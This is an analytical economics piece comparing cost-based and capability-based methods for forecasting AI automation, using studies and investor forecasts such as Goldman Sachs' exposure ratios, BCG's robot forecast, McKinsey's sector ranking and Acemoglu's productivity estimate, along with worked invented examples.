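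Hampole and colleagues' model predicts that AI can affect two jobs with the same average exposure in opposite ways. Suppose AI can do 40% of the work in each job. In the first, it can do 40% of every task. In the second, it can do all of two of the five equally long tasks and none of the other three. The second worker can give up those two tasks and spend more time on the rest, as in Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model. The first worker has no unaffected tasks to move to. Hampole and colleagues illustrate the two cases with a chatbot that handles all of a customer service agent's tasks moderately well and a system that only files expense reports.

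The data fit the prediction. An occupation's share of its employer's workforce fell by about 14% for each standard deviation increase in average exposure, and rose by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks. Firms that adopt AI differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used hiring networks to separate the effect of AI from those differences. A firm that usually recruits from companies with many AI specialists tends to hire some, whether or not it has an unusual need for them. The method works only if those recruiting habits don't affect the firm's growth in some other way.

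Firms that used more AI also grew faster, and this offset much of the loss. Within firms, the best-paid and most exposed occupations shrank by about 3.5% relative to the least exposed. But their share of total employment rose slightly because the firms that employed them grew faster. An exposure index would have ranked food preparation among the safest jobs because AI could do very little of the work, yet food preparation workers lost share because their employers didn't use AI and grew more slowly.

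AI accounted for about 14% of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment changed. About half of that came from changes within firms and the rest from differences in how much AI each occupation's employers used. The data end in 2023, so the results mostly concern older forms of AI, which firms had to build with specialists. A firm gains less of an advantage from a chatbot that all its competitors can subscribe to, so growth may offset fewer job losses than it did with older AI.

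The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has tracked employment since ChatGPT's release using payroll records from 25,000 US firms, covering 4.6 million workers in November 2022. From then until April 2026, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth, or about 4% and 7% in total. The gap is much wider among workers aged 22 to 25, whose numbers in the most exposed occupations have shrunk.

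Among those young workers, employment did worse in occupations where people more often hand whole tasks to Claude, but showed no clear pattern in occupations where they use it to help with their own work. This would be expected if replacing labor matters more than adoption itself. The lab's sample includes only firms that stayed in the data for five years, so it leaves out start-ups and failed companies, which account for part of the growth and decline that mattered so much in Hampole and colleagues' study. The comparison group is also small, because the least exposed occupations employed only 6.4% of the workers.

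Other researchers reach a wide range of conclusions, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarizes several of them:

- Johnston and Makridis, using US data up to 2024, found that employment grew more in sectors with greater exposure to AI.
- The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure and total employment, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag found no effect on total employment.
- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI cut junior employment sharply compared with firms that didn't.
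- Humlum and Vestergaard found similar differences between age groups in Denmark, but the changes at individual firms had nothing to do with whether the firm encouraged the use of AI.
- Tucker found less hiring of young workers in exposed US industries after ChatGPT's release, although some of the decline may have started earlier.

Some of these results are compatible, because exposed sectors can grow while losing junior jobs if firms that use AI win customers from other firms and hire fewer beginners. The Danish result is harder to reconcile with the others because it suggests that something other than AI caused the age pattern. Johnston and Makridis's data also end before AI agents were widely used. For now, exposure is a better predictor of which kinds of jobs employers cut than of which industries shrink.

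### From expected winners to sold shares

Investors have used industry cost structures to forecast profits, and with more money at stake than economists have. Goldman's strategists calculate

labor costs ÷ revenue × share of the wage bill exposed to AI

which is the exposed wage bill divided by revenue. In August 2023 a team led by Ryan Hammond used the two measures to pick 50 companies as long-term beneficiaries of AI, many of them in industries with a lot of office workers, such as software and professional services. Daniel (2023), in *A.I. could boost earnings nearly 20% by replacing human jobs, Goldman says*, reports that the team expected widespread adoption to raise the earnings of the median large US company by 19%.

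The labor figures are rough estimates. Tickmill's *Institutional Insight* (2025), a broker's summary of a Goldman note, puts labor costs at 12% of revenue for the S&P 500 as a whole, ranging from 4% in energy to 20% among industrial firms. Goldman based these figures on the number of employees and median pay that companies report. A few very high salaries raise average pay without changing the median, so this method will understate labor costs at some of the banks and software companies that the screen is meant to find.

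Academic work from the same year was consistent with Goldman's list. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) scored listed US companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. In the weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the more exposed companies outperformed the rest. The difference could only have reflected investors' hopes, since hardly any firm had used ChatGPT by then. According to Hampole and colleagues, a later version of the paper argues that generative AI has helped firms become more profitable by reducing labor costs.

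Those hopes did not last. Oninvest's *Goldman* reports that a later version of Goldman's basket of expected winners returned 16% between December 2023 and November 2025, while the equal-weighted S&P 500 returned 23%. The bank treated the gap as a buying opportunity. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the companies' share prices had also fallen behind their earnings.

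In February 2026, new AI tools set off a sell-off in software shares. Investors moved into "HALO" companies, short for "heavy assets, low obsolescence". Semafor's *Wall Street’s HALO trade ramps up* (2026) cites McDonald's and the tractor maker John Deere among the companies whose shares rose. La Monica's *The Anti-AI Trade Is Red Hot. Here's What's Beating Artificial-Intelligence Stocks* reports that Goldman's basket of capital-intensive European companies had beaten its capital-light basket by 35% since 2025.

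Goldman's analysts now used much the same ratio to look for companies at risk. According to Benzinga's *Winners And Losers Of AI* (2026), the bank combined each firm's exposed wages with its labor costs relative to revenue, and separately compared its tangible assets with its revenue. Software and professional services, two of the industries expected to gain most in 2023, were among those with the highest labor costs. A fund of US software shares had lost 21% since the start of the year.

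Werther (2026), in *Gewinnexplosion dank KI?*, reports that Goldman used the ratio to pick winners again in August. It listed companies with high labor costs and high exposure, this time comparing each company with others in its own industry. The companies had talked about AI savings when presenting their results, but the savings had not yet shown up in those results.

### Who keeps the savings

A high ratio can mean either gain or danger because it measures only how much money is at stake. The table shows two invented firms, each with revenue of 100 and profit of 10. A quarter of each firm's wage bill is exposed, and AI saves 60 cents on each exposed dollar after the cost of the AI. Sales stay the same.

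| | Labor-heavy firm | Asset-heavy firm |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 40 | 8 |
| Possible saving | 6 | 1.2 |
| Profit if the firm saves and prices don't change | 16 | 11.2 |
| Profit if the firm saves and competition lowers prices by as much | 10 | 10 |
| Profit if competition lowers prices but the firm hasn't automated | 4 | 8.8 |

The labor-heavy firm's profit could rise or fall by 60%, and the asset-heavy firm's by only 12%. Labor costs determine the size of the change. Whether profit rises or falls depends on competition, so a forecaster needs to know how easily competitors can copy the saving and how easily new firms can enter the market.

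A company that builds its own AI system may keep its cost advantage for years, but if it subscribes to the same chatbot as everyone else, its competitors can cut their costs in the same month. Subscriptions cost little to set up, so competitors can adopt them easily and the savings are hard to keep. Firms can keep more of the savings if customers find it hard to switch, if regulators limit who can enter the industry, or if a newcomer would first have to build a mine or a power grid.

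Tangible capital may therefore be more useful for predicting which firms' profits are safe from new competitors than for forecasting the adoption of AI software. A low labor share also doesn't always mean high tangible capital. Goldman's analysis puts goods retailers among the industries with low labor costs relative to revenue, yet retail is one of the industries in the bank's capital-light European basket. McDonald's is another awkward case. Restaurants employ many people, but AI can't do most of their work. Franchisees also run most McDonald's restaurants, so those workers' wages don't appear in the company's accounts.

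Software companies have high labor costs, but investors also worry that customers will use Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini instead of buying the companies' products. A software firm with very few employees would be just as vulnerable to that threat. The fall in software shares is therefore weak evidence that high labor costs are dangerous.

Competition also affects jobs and profits in opposite ways. Suppose AI takes over all the exposed hours at the labor-heavy firm, a quarter of its total. If all the firms in the industry keep the savings, their profits rise and employment falls by 25%. If competition lowers prices by 6% and η is 2.5, output rises by about 15% and employment falls by only about 14%, but profit margins hardly improve. An investor judging by profits and a trade union judging by jobs could therefore correctly reach different conclusions about whether AI has disrupted the same industry.

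So far there is little sign that firms outside the technology industry are keeping large savings from AI. In August 2026, Goldman found that companies' AI spending had jumped without a corresponding increase in earnings (PYMNTS, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings*). In October, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" outside Big Tech (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Competition may have forced firms to pass the savings on to customers, or the savings may have been small. The second explanation seems more likely, since most firms still use AI for only a few tasks.

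### What share prices cannot show

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so it can fall long before anything happens to the company. If a firm's profits are constant and investors require a return of 8% a year, profits more than ten years away account for about 46% of its value. Investors who sold software shares in February 2026 may have been worried about 2027 or about 2040, and forecasters can't tell which from the price. This seriously limits the use of share prices in forecasting where automation will land first.

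The move into asset-heavy companies had causes other than fear of AI. Goldman credits higher real yields, geopolitical fragmentation and changes in supply chains. Goldman Sachs' *Could Value Stocks Benefit from the AI Rout?* (2026) adds that utilities and similar companies were benefiting from data center construction, so some investors bought them because they expected AI to spread quickly, not to avoid it. Morningstar's *Could European Stocks Be the Home of the Anti-AI Trade?* reports that the Iran war hurt many capital-intensive businesses by raising oil prices, while European energy shares were up 41% for the year.

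Emerging markets show that stock returns can exaggerate how much investors are fleeing AI disruption. Goldman Sachs calculated that a basket of capital-intensive companies there would have gained 115% between late 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 7% for capital-light ones. The bank's *HALO Stocks in Emerging Markets Could Extend Rally as Heavy Industries Surge* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to better earnings. Analysts had raised their earnings forecasts for the capital-intensive companies by 45% during the year and left those for the capital-light companies unchanged. The capital-intensive basket also included semiconductor makers, which sell to the AI industry.

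A change in share prices can partly reverse an earlier one. Capital-light companies in Europe used to trade at higher prices relative to their earnings than capital-intensive ones, but by February the two groups were almost level. Investors may have decided that software companies had been overpriced. Broad sector figures are even harder to interpret, because the technology sector contains both software companies and the chip makers that profit from AI. Technology shares worldwide gained 28.4% in the first half of 2026, despite the software sell-off, and then lost more than 11% by early November, according to EconoTimes' *Health Care, Consumer Staples Outpace Tech in Second Half So Far* (2026).

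Share prices also cover only listed companies, which leaves out most law firms, medical practices and small shops. And they reflect profits, not jobs. If a company replaces a third of its staff and keeps the savings, its shares will probably rise, while a company that passes every saving on to its customers might keep most of its staff and its shares might stay flat.

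## Cost-based and capability-based forecasts compared

Some published forecasts give dates and quantities for automation, whereas share prices don't show when investors expect it to arrive. A few of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### A robot forecast based on costs

In *How Robots Will Redefine Competitiveness* (2015), Zinser, Rose and Sirkin of Boston Consulting Group forecast robot use by assuming that manufacturers start buying robots in earnest once human labor costs 15% more than robot labor. A US welder cost about $25 an hour and a welding robot about $8, so welding was well past that threshold. A robot that could do many kinds of work cost $28 an hour, but they expected that to fall below $20 by 2020.

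The table compares BCG's forecasts with 2025 figures from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). BCG's country shares covered the whole decade, so the last two rows are only a rough check.

| | BCG's forecast | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in use | Over 4 million | 5 million |
| Robots installed in the year | Over 500,000, or over 700,000 in an aggressive scenario | About 600,000 |
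| Share installed in China, the US, Japan, Germany and South Korea | About 80% | About 80% |
| Share installed in China and the US | About half | About 65% |

The totals came closer to the actual figures after ten years than most other forecasts in this field. The number of robots in use had been growing by 2% to 3% a year, and extending that trend would have given fewer than 2 million in 2025.

The forecast succeeded partly because its errors canceled out. For 2025, BCG's baseline implied about 250,000 installations in China and the United States combined, and about the same number elsewhere. The actual figures were roughly 392,000 and 208,000. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) quotes IFR's president, who credits a national robotics strategy that China started ten years ago. Comparing wages with robot prices would not have predicted that. BCG also expected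 robots to do 40% of manufacturing tasks in South Korea by 2025, but installations there have been flat since 2019.

BCG was less accurate about which industries would follow the leaders. In a companion article, *Industries and Economies Leading the Robotics Revolution*, it wrote that the industries with the largest labor shares are generally the most likely to automate. BCG's own ranking barely follows this rule. Labor made up about 30% of production costs in apparel, furniture, fabricated metals, electronics and printing, but of these BCG expected only electronics to be among the leaders. Robots couldn't handle cloth well, for example, so clothing factories were poor candidates for automation despite their high labor costs.

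BCG expected four groups of industries (computers and electronics, electrical equipment, transportation equipment, and machinery) to install about 75% of robots through 2025. The closest categories in Xinhua's figures accounted for 72% of Chinese installations in 2025, but only about half of those in the United States. These groups already had nearly three-quarters of the world's robots in 2015, so assuming no change would have worked equally well. BCG also called food processing a poor fit for robots, but IFR now names food as one of the industries behind the growth in US installations.

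### A sector ranking based on capability

*A Future That Works* (McKinsey Global Institute, 2017) contains a capability-based ranking of sectors. It split occupations into about 2,000 activities and estimated how much working time existing technology could automate in each sector. Accommodation and food came first at 73%, followed by manufacturing at 60% and retail at 53%. Wholesale (44%) and finance (43%) were in the middle, while health care and information (both 36%) and professional services (35%) were near the bottom.

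For generative AI, this order was almost exactly backwards. Across these eight sectors, McKinsey's percentages have a rank correlation of about −0.89 with the share of firms using AI in late 2025. Labor's share of gross output has a rank correlation of 0.10 with that same measure, which makes it useless as a predictor here.

That test is harsh, because McKinsey was estimating the potential of all automation, including robots, and not the order in which firms would adopt chatbots. Its ranking fits physical automation somewhat better, since factories have bought millions of robots, but restaurants don't seem to have led there either. According to IFR (2026), companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, and the largest group, 117,000, were for transport and logistics. That category is based on task, not buyer, so it may include some robots that restaurants use to carry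 dishes.

The forecast missed mainly because the technology changed direction. In 2017, machines were better at repetitive physical work than at writing, so sectors that employed many writers looked safe. A capability-based forecast can therefore go badly wrong if forecasters assume that machines' current strengths are permanent.

### Acemoglu's estimate, term by term

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, over ten years. The estimate first circulated in 2024. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that the economy's gain is the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on them:

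gain = exposed share of work × cost-effective share × labor cost saved per task × labor's share of costs

With Acemoglu's inputs, this is 19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57%, or about 0.7%.

The exposed share comes from Eloundou's ratings, and the cost-effective share is Svanberg and colleagues' result for computer vision. Multiplying the two gives the share of work that AI takes on, 4.6%. The 27% labor saving is the average of two experiments with generative AI, in which customer service agents gained 14% and writers 40%. The last term converts the labor saving into a saving on total cost. Acemoglu then lowers the result to about 0.55% because he expects smaller savings on tasks where good answers are harder to tell from bad ones.

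The second term is the easiest to challenge because it applies the cost of building vision systems to work done by language models that firms can rent. The table changes only that term.

| Cost-effective share | Assumption | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | Li and colleagues, separate systems for each firm | 0.33% |
| 23% | Svanberg and colleagues, separate systems for each firm | 0.70% |
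| 96.7% | Li and colleagues, one system per industry group | 3.0% |
| 100% | Every exposed task is worth automating | 3.1% |

Sharing systems raises the estimate ninefold in Li and colleagues' figures. But even if cost were never a barrier, the gain would be only 3.1%, or about 0.3% a year, because the other terms still limit it.

The two results from Li and colleagues are probably too low. Their percentages already count only the labor that AI saves, so multiplying by 27% discounts the saving twice. Leaving out the 27% gives 1.2% for separate systems and 11% for shared ones, before subtracting the cost of the AI. The 11% is likely too high for language models, since it would hold only if AI took over nearly all exposed work, as shared vision systems do in the model.

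Changing the saving per task makes a bigger difference than changing the cost-effective share alone. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with a higher one that uses Anthropic's data, and attributes the entire gap to the saving per task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) leaves out the cost-effective share and projects that better models will raise workers' productivity on exposed tasks by an average of 175%. Its calculation, 19.9% × 175.1% × 57%, gives a gain of about 20% over a decade.

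The 20% estimate is too high even if the productivity projection is right. A worker who is 175% more productive does 2.75 times as much in an hour, which cuts the labor needed for each piece of work by 64%. Labor savings can't exceed 100%, so the formula should use 64% rather than 175%. The result is then about 7%, still ten times Acemoglu's 0.7%.

Acemoglu's forecast runs until the mid-2030s, so it can't be fully judged yet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.55% over the decade, with firms profitably automating around 5% of tasks. That averages 0.055 percentage points a year, so if AI added 0.6 points to productivity growth in a single year, it would exceed the forecast for the whole decade.

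AI may already have raised productivity growth. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that a doubling of productivity growth in 2025 marked the start of large gains from AI. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first saw no effect in national statistics but found signs of one after a large upward revision to the data in early 2026. Productivity growth also varies widely from year to year for other reasons, so neither account establishes how much AI contributed.

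Surveys of workers also suggest the estimate is low. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2% of labor (4.6% × 27%) over ten years. Workers in hospitality already report saving about 1% of their hours, and those in information, finance and professional services report saving 3% to 4%. The forecast could still be right if workers overestimate their savings or spend the saved time on something that adds little to output.

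*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, and doubted that it was near. So the disagreement is largely about capability. The formula can produce a large gain, but not when its inputs are exposure ratings from 2023 and experiments with the chatbots of that time.

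### Exposure times expected adoption

Unlike Acemoglu's estimate, the OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) gives separate figures for each industry. It multiplies each sector's exposure to AI by the share of the sector expected to adopt it and by the gain on each task, then combines the sectors, allowing for what they buy from each other. It projects that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services such as finance and information.

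Multiplying exposure by adoption widens the differences between sectors. Suppose one sector has 60% of its work exposed and an adoption rate of 50%, and another has 30% exposed and a rate of 20%. The first is twice as exposed, but its score is five times as high (30% against 6%).

Filippucci and colleagues assumed that AI adoption would reach 23% to 40% after ten years, based partly on how earlier technologies spread. The Census Bureau found that about 25% of US businesses already used AI in late 2026, but it counts any use at all, and most adopters use AI in only a few functions, so this figure doesn't show that the 23% assumption was too low. The forecast order of sectors looks right so far, but it wasn't difficult to predict because surveys already showed by 2024 which sectors were ahead.

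### One worker in eleven

Goldman Sachs' economists, who also forecast productivity, expected in *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) that AI would displace 6% to 7% of workers over ten years and raise unemployment by 0.6 percentage points. Unemployment rises by much less because most displaced workers find other jobs. If about 0.65% of workers lose their jobs to AI each year and take an average of 11 months to find new ones, unemployment is 0.6 points higher. If the same displacement happened over five years, the rise in unemployment would roughly double.

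By June the economist Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, put the figure at about 9%, or one worker in eleven. He described these workers as "reallocated to new positions", which sounds much milder than "displaced". His October note kept 9% as an upper limit and added that slower hiring would lower employment by another 3%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that the earlier estimate of 6% to 7% and the later 9% both assume AI raises productivity by 15%, about 20 times Acemoglu's figure before the adjustment for harder tasks. So the revision doesn't reflect a more optimistic view of the technology. It is also small compared with the uncertainty in Goldman's 2025 range of 3% to 14%.

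Briggs's more useful claim is that automation's job losses come mostly in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, held steady in expansions and fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an additional 4% over five years for each percentage point of national unemployment. If the pattern holds for AI, a recession that raised unemployment by three points would reduce employment in such occupations by another 12% over five years.

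One explanation, from other Goldman economists in 2025, is that companies use recessions to lay off workers in their less productive areas. But factories and offices also lose orders in a recession, so many of those jobs might have disappeared even without new technology. The evidence for automation is that routine jobs did not recover their share afterwards.

A forecaster who accepts the claim should expect adoption and disruption to happen at different times. An industry could use AI for years with little effect on its headcount, then cut jobs sharply in the next downturn. That delay makes Goldman's forecast hard to test, because a lack of layoffs in good years would not be evidence against it.

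### Three invented industries

The published forecasts differ in date, subject and technology, so their track records don't show how much the choice of method affected accuracy. The next example applies a cost-structure model, a capability-based model and a combined model to the same invented figures.

| Input | Customer support | Restaurants | Legal services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of revenue | 60% | 35% | 50% |
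| Exposed part of the wage bill | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Hourly wage for exposed work | $24 | $15 | $90 |
| Price of AI per hour of work it takes over | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| Work AI does acceptably | 80% | 92% | 84% |
| Standard the industry requires | 90% | 90% | 96% |

The cost-structure model ranks industries by

saving as a share of revenue = labor's share × exposed part × (1 − price of AI ÷ wage)

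Legal services would save 50% × 40% × (1 − 18/90), or 16%. Customer support would save 9%, while restaurants would lose 1.4% because AI costs more than the staff who take orders.

The capability-based model leaves out wages and predicts when AI will meet each industry's standard for failures. In an example where AI's failure rate halves every year, restaurants can use it now. Customer support has to wait one year for failures to fall from 20% to 10%, and legal services two years for them to fall from 16% to 4%. Legal services wait longer, even though AI starts with a lower failure rate there, because their clients tolerate fewer mistakes.

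The combined model includes an industry only if AI meets the standard and saves money, then ranks the included industries by the amount saved. The next table shows the three rankings after the price of AI falls tenfold, to $1.80 an hour, and after AI failures fall by three-quarters.

| | Cost-structure model | Capability-based model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Legal 16%, support 9%, restaurants −1.4% | Restaurants now, support in 1 year, legal in 2 years | None |
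| Price falls tenfold | Support 33%, legal 20%, restaurants 6% | No change | Restaurants only |
| Failures fall by three-quarters | No change from the start | All three now | Legal, then support |
| Both | Support 33%, legal 20%, restaurants 6% | All three now | Support, legal, restaurants |

At the initial price of AI, the cost-structure and capability-based models make opposite predictions about where automation will happen first, and the combined model predicts none. As the price falls, customer support moves ahead of legal services in the cost-structure model. When AI is nearly free, the wage drops out of the formula, leaving labor's share of costs multiplied by the exposed part. Labor's share therefore affects this ranking most when the price of AI no longer prevents anyone from adopting it.

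After the reliability gain, the capability-based model can no longer rank the industries, because AI meets all three standards. The combined model responds to both changes, and the industry it ranks first depends on which one happens. A forecaster using it has to predict price and reliability separately, and so needs more information than with either of the other models and can make more kinds of error.

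The example leaves out human review, which lets a firm use AI before it is reliable enough to work alone. If lawyers could bring AI's drafts up to standard with review that took 30% of the original hours, legal services would save 10% of revenue at the start and come first in the combined model. Customer support would lose money with the same amount of review, because AI already costs three-quarters of the wage.

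### Choosing between them

Cost-structure models suit expensive machines with well-known abilities. In 2015 people knew that robots could weld car bodies, but not how many factories could justify the price. BCG could estimate that number from wages and falling equipment costs.

Capability-based models suit technologies that cost little to try and are gaining abilities quickly. Few firms need a financial case to let staff use a chatbot, so its use depends more on what it can do than on its cost. Exposure scores that include no prices explain about half of the variation in AI use between US occupations. McKinsey's record shows how important it is to keep such scores up to date.

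The inputs to cost-structure models can go out of date before the results are published, as happened with the 23% estimate. Brookings argues that developers could reach almost any level of performance at some price, so a more capable system at the same price is equivalent to a cheaper system with the same ability. A cost model can therefore include progress in capability as a falling price. In practice, this only helps if someone can estimate what the better system would cost, and in 2017 there was no price to look up for a machine that drafts contracts.

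Capability-based models have the opposite problem, because firms often leave work to people after machines can do it. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) gives the best-known example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because image recognition would soon make them obsolete. Ten years later, the paper notes, the American College of Radiology called workforce shortages the profession's biggest challenge. Defenders of capability-based models can reply that this was a bad use of the method. Finding abnormalities on scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and a forecast that scored every task would have shown that.

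Some forecasters already mix the two approaches, as Lindenlaub and colleagues do in their index and Dominski and colleagues in their four-stage scores.

### Regulation and liability

Basic cost-based and capability-based models both leave out regulation and liability. Even a full task list, for example, would not show who is responsible when AI misses a tumor. Regulation and liability also need to be treated differently from each other.

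A forecaster can add liability to a cost model as an expected cost. In the invented law industry, AI saves $72 on each hour of work. Suppose each document takes an hour, and AI makes a serious mistake in 4 more documents per 100 than a lawyer would. If a mistake costs the firm $1,000, the expected cost is $40 per document, and AI still saves money. Once a mistake costs more than $1,800, it no longer does. A tenfold fall in the price of AI raises that limit only to $2,205, while halving the additional mistakes raises it to $3,600. If the supplier agreed to cover the losses, the firm would adopt AI sooner, but the supplier would have to charge more.

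Cheaper AI can't overcome a legal ban. If only a licensed professional may sign a document, AI can shorten the preparation but can't remove the need for the signature, so the date of full automation depends on legislators. A requirement that a person review each document sets a minimum number of hours that even perfect AI can't reduce.

BCG tried to account for regulation. Zinser and colleagues expected slow adoption in countries such as France, Italy and Spain, despite high wages, because dismissing workers was difficult and expensive. The record is mixed. Robot installations fell in all three countries in 2025, according to IFR. But Western Europe had 267 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, compared with 204 in North America, according to an IFR release on Business Wire. The regional figure includes many robots bought before BCG made its forecast, and it also covers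 Germany, which BCG expected to adopt faster than its neighbors.
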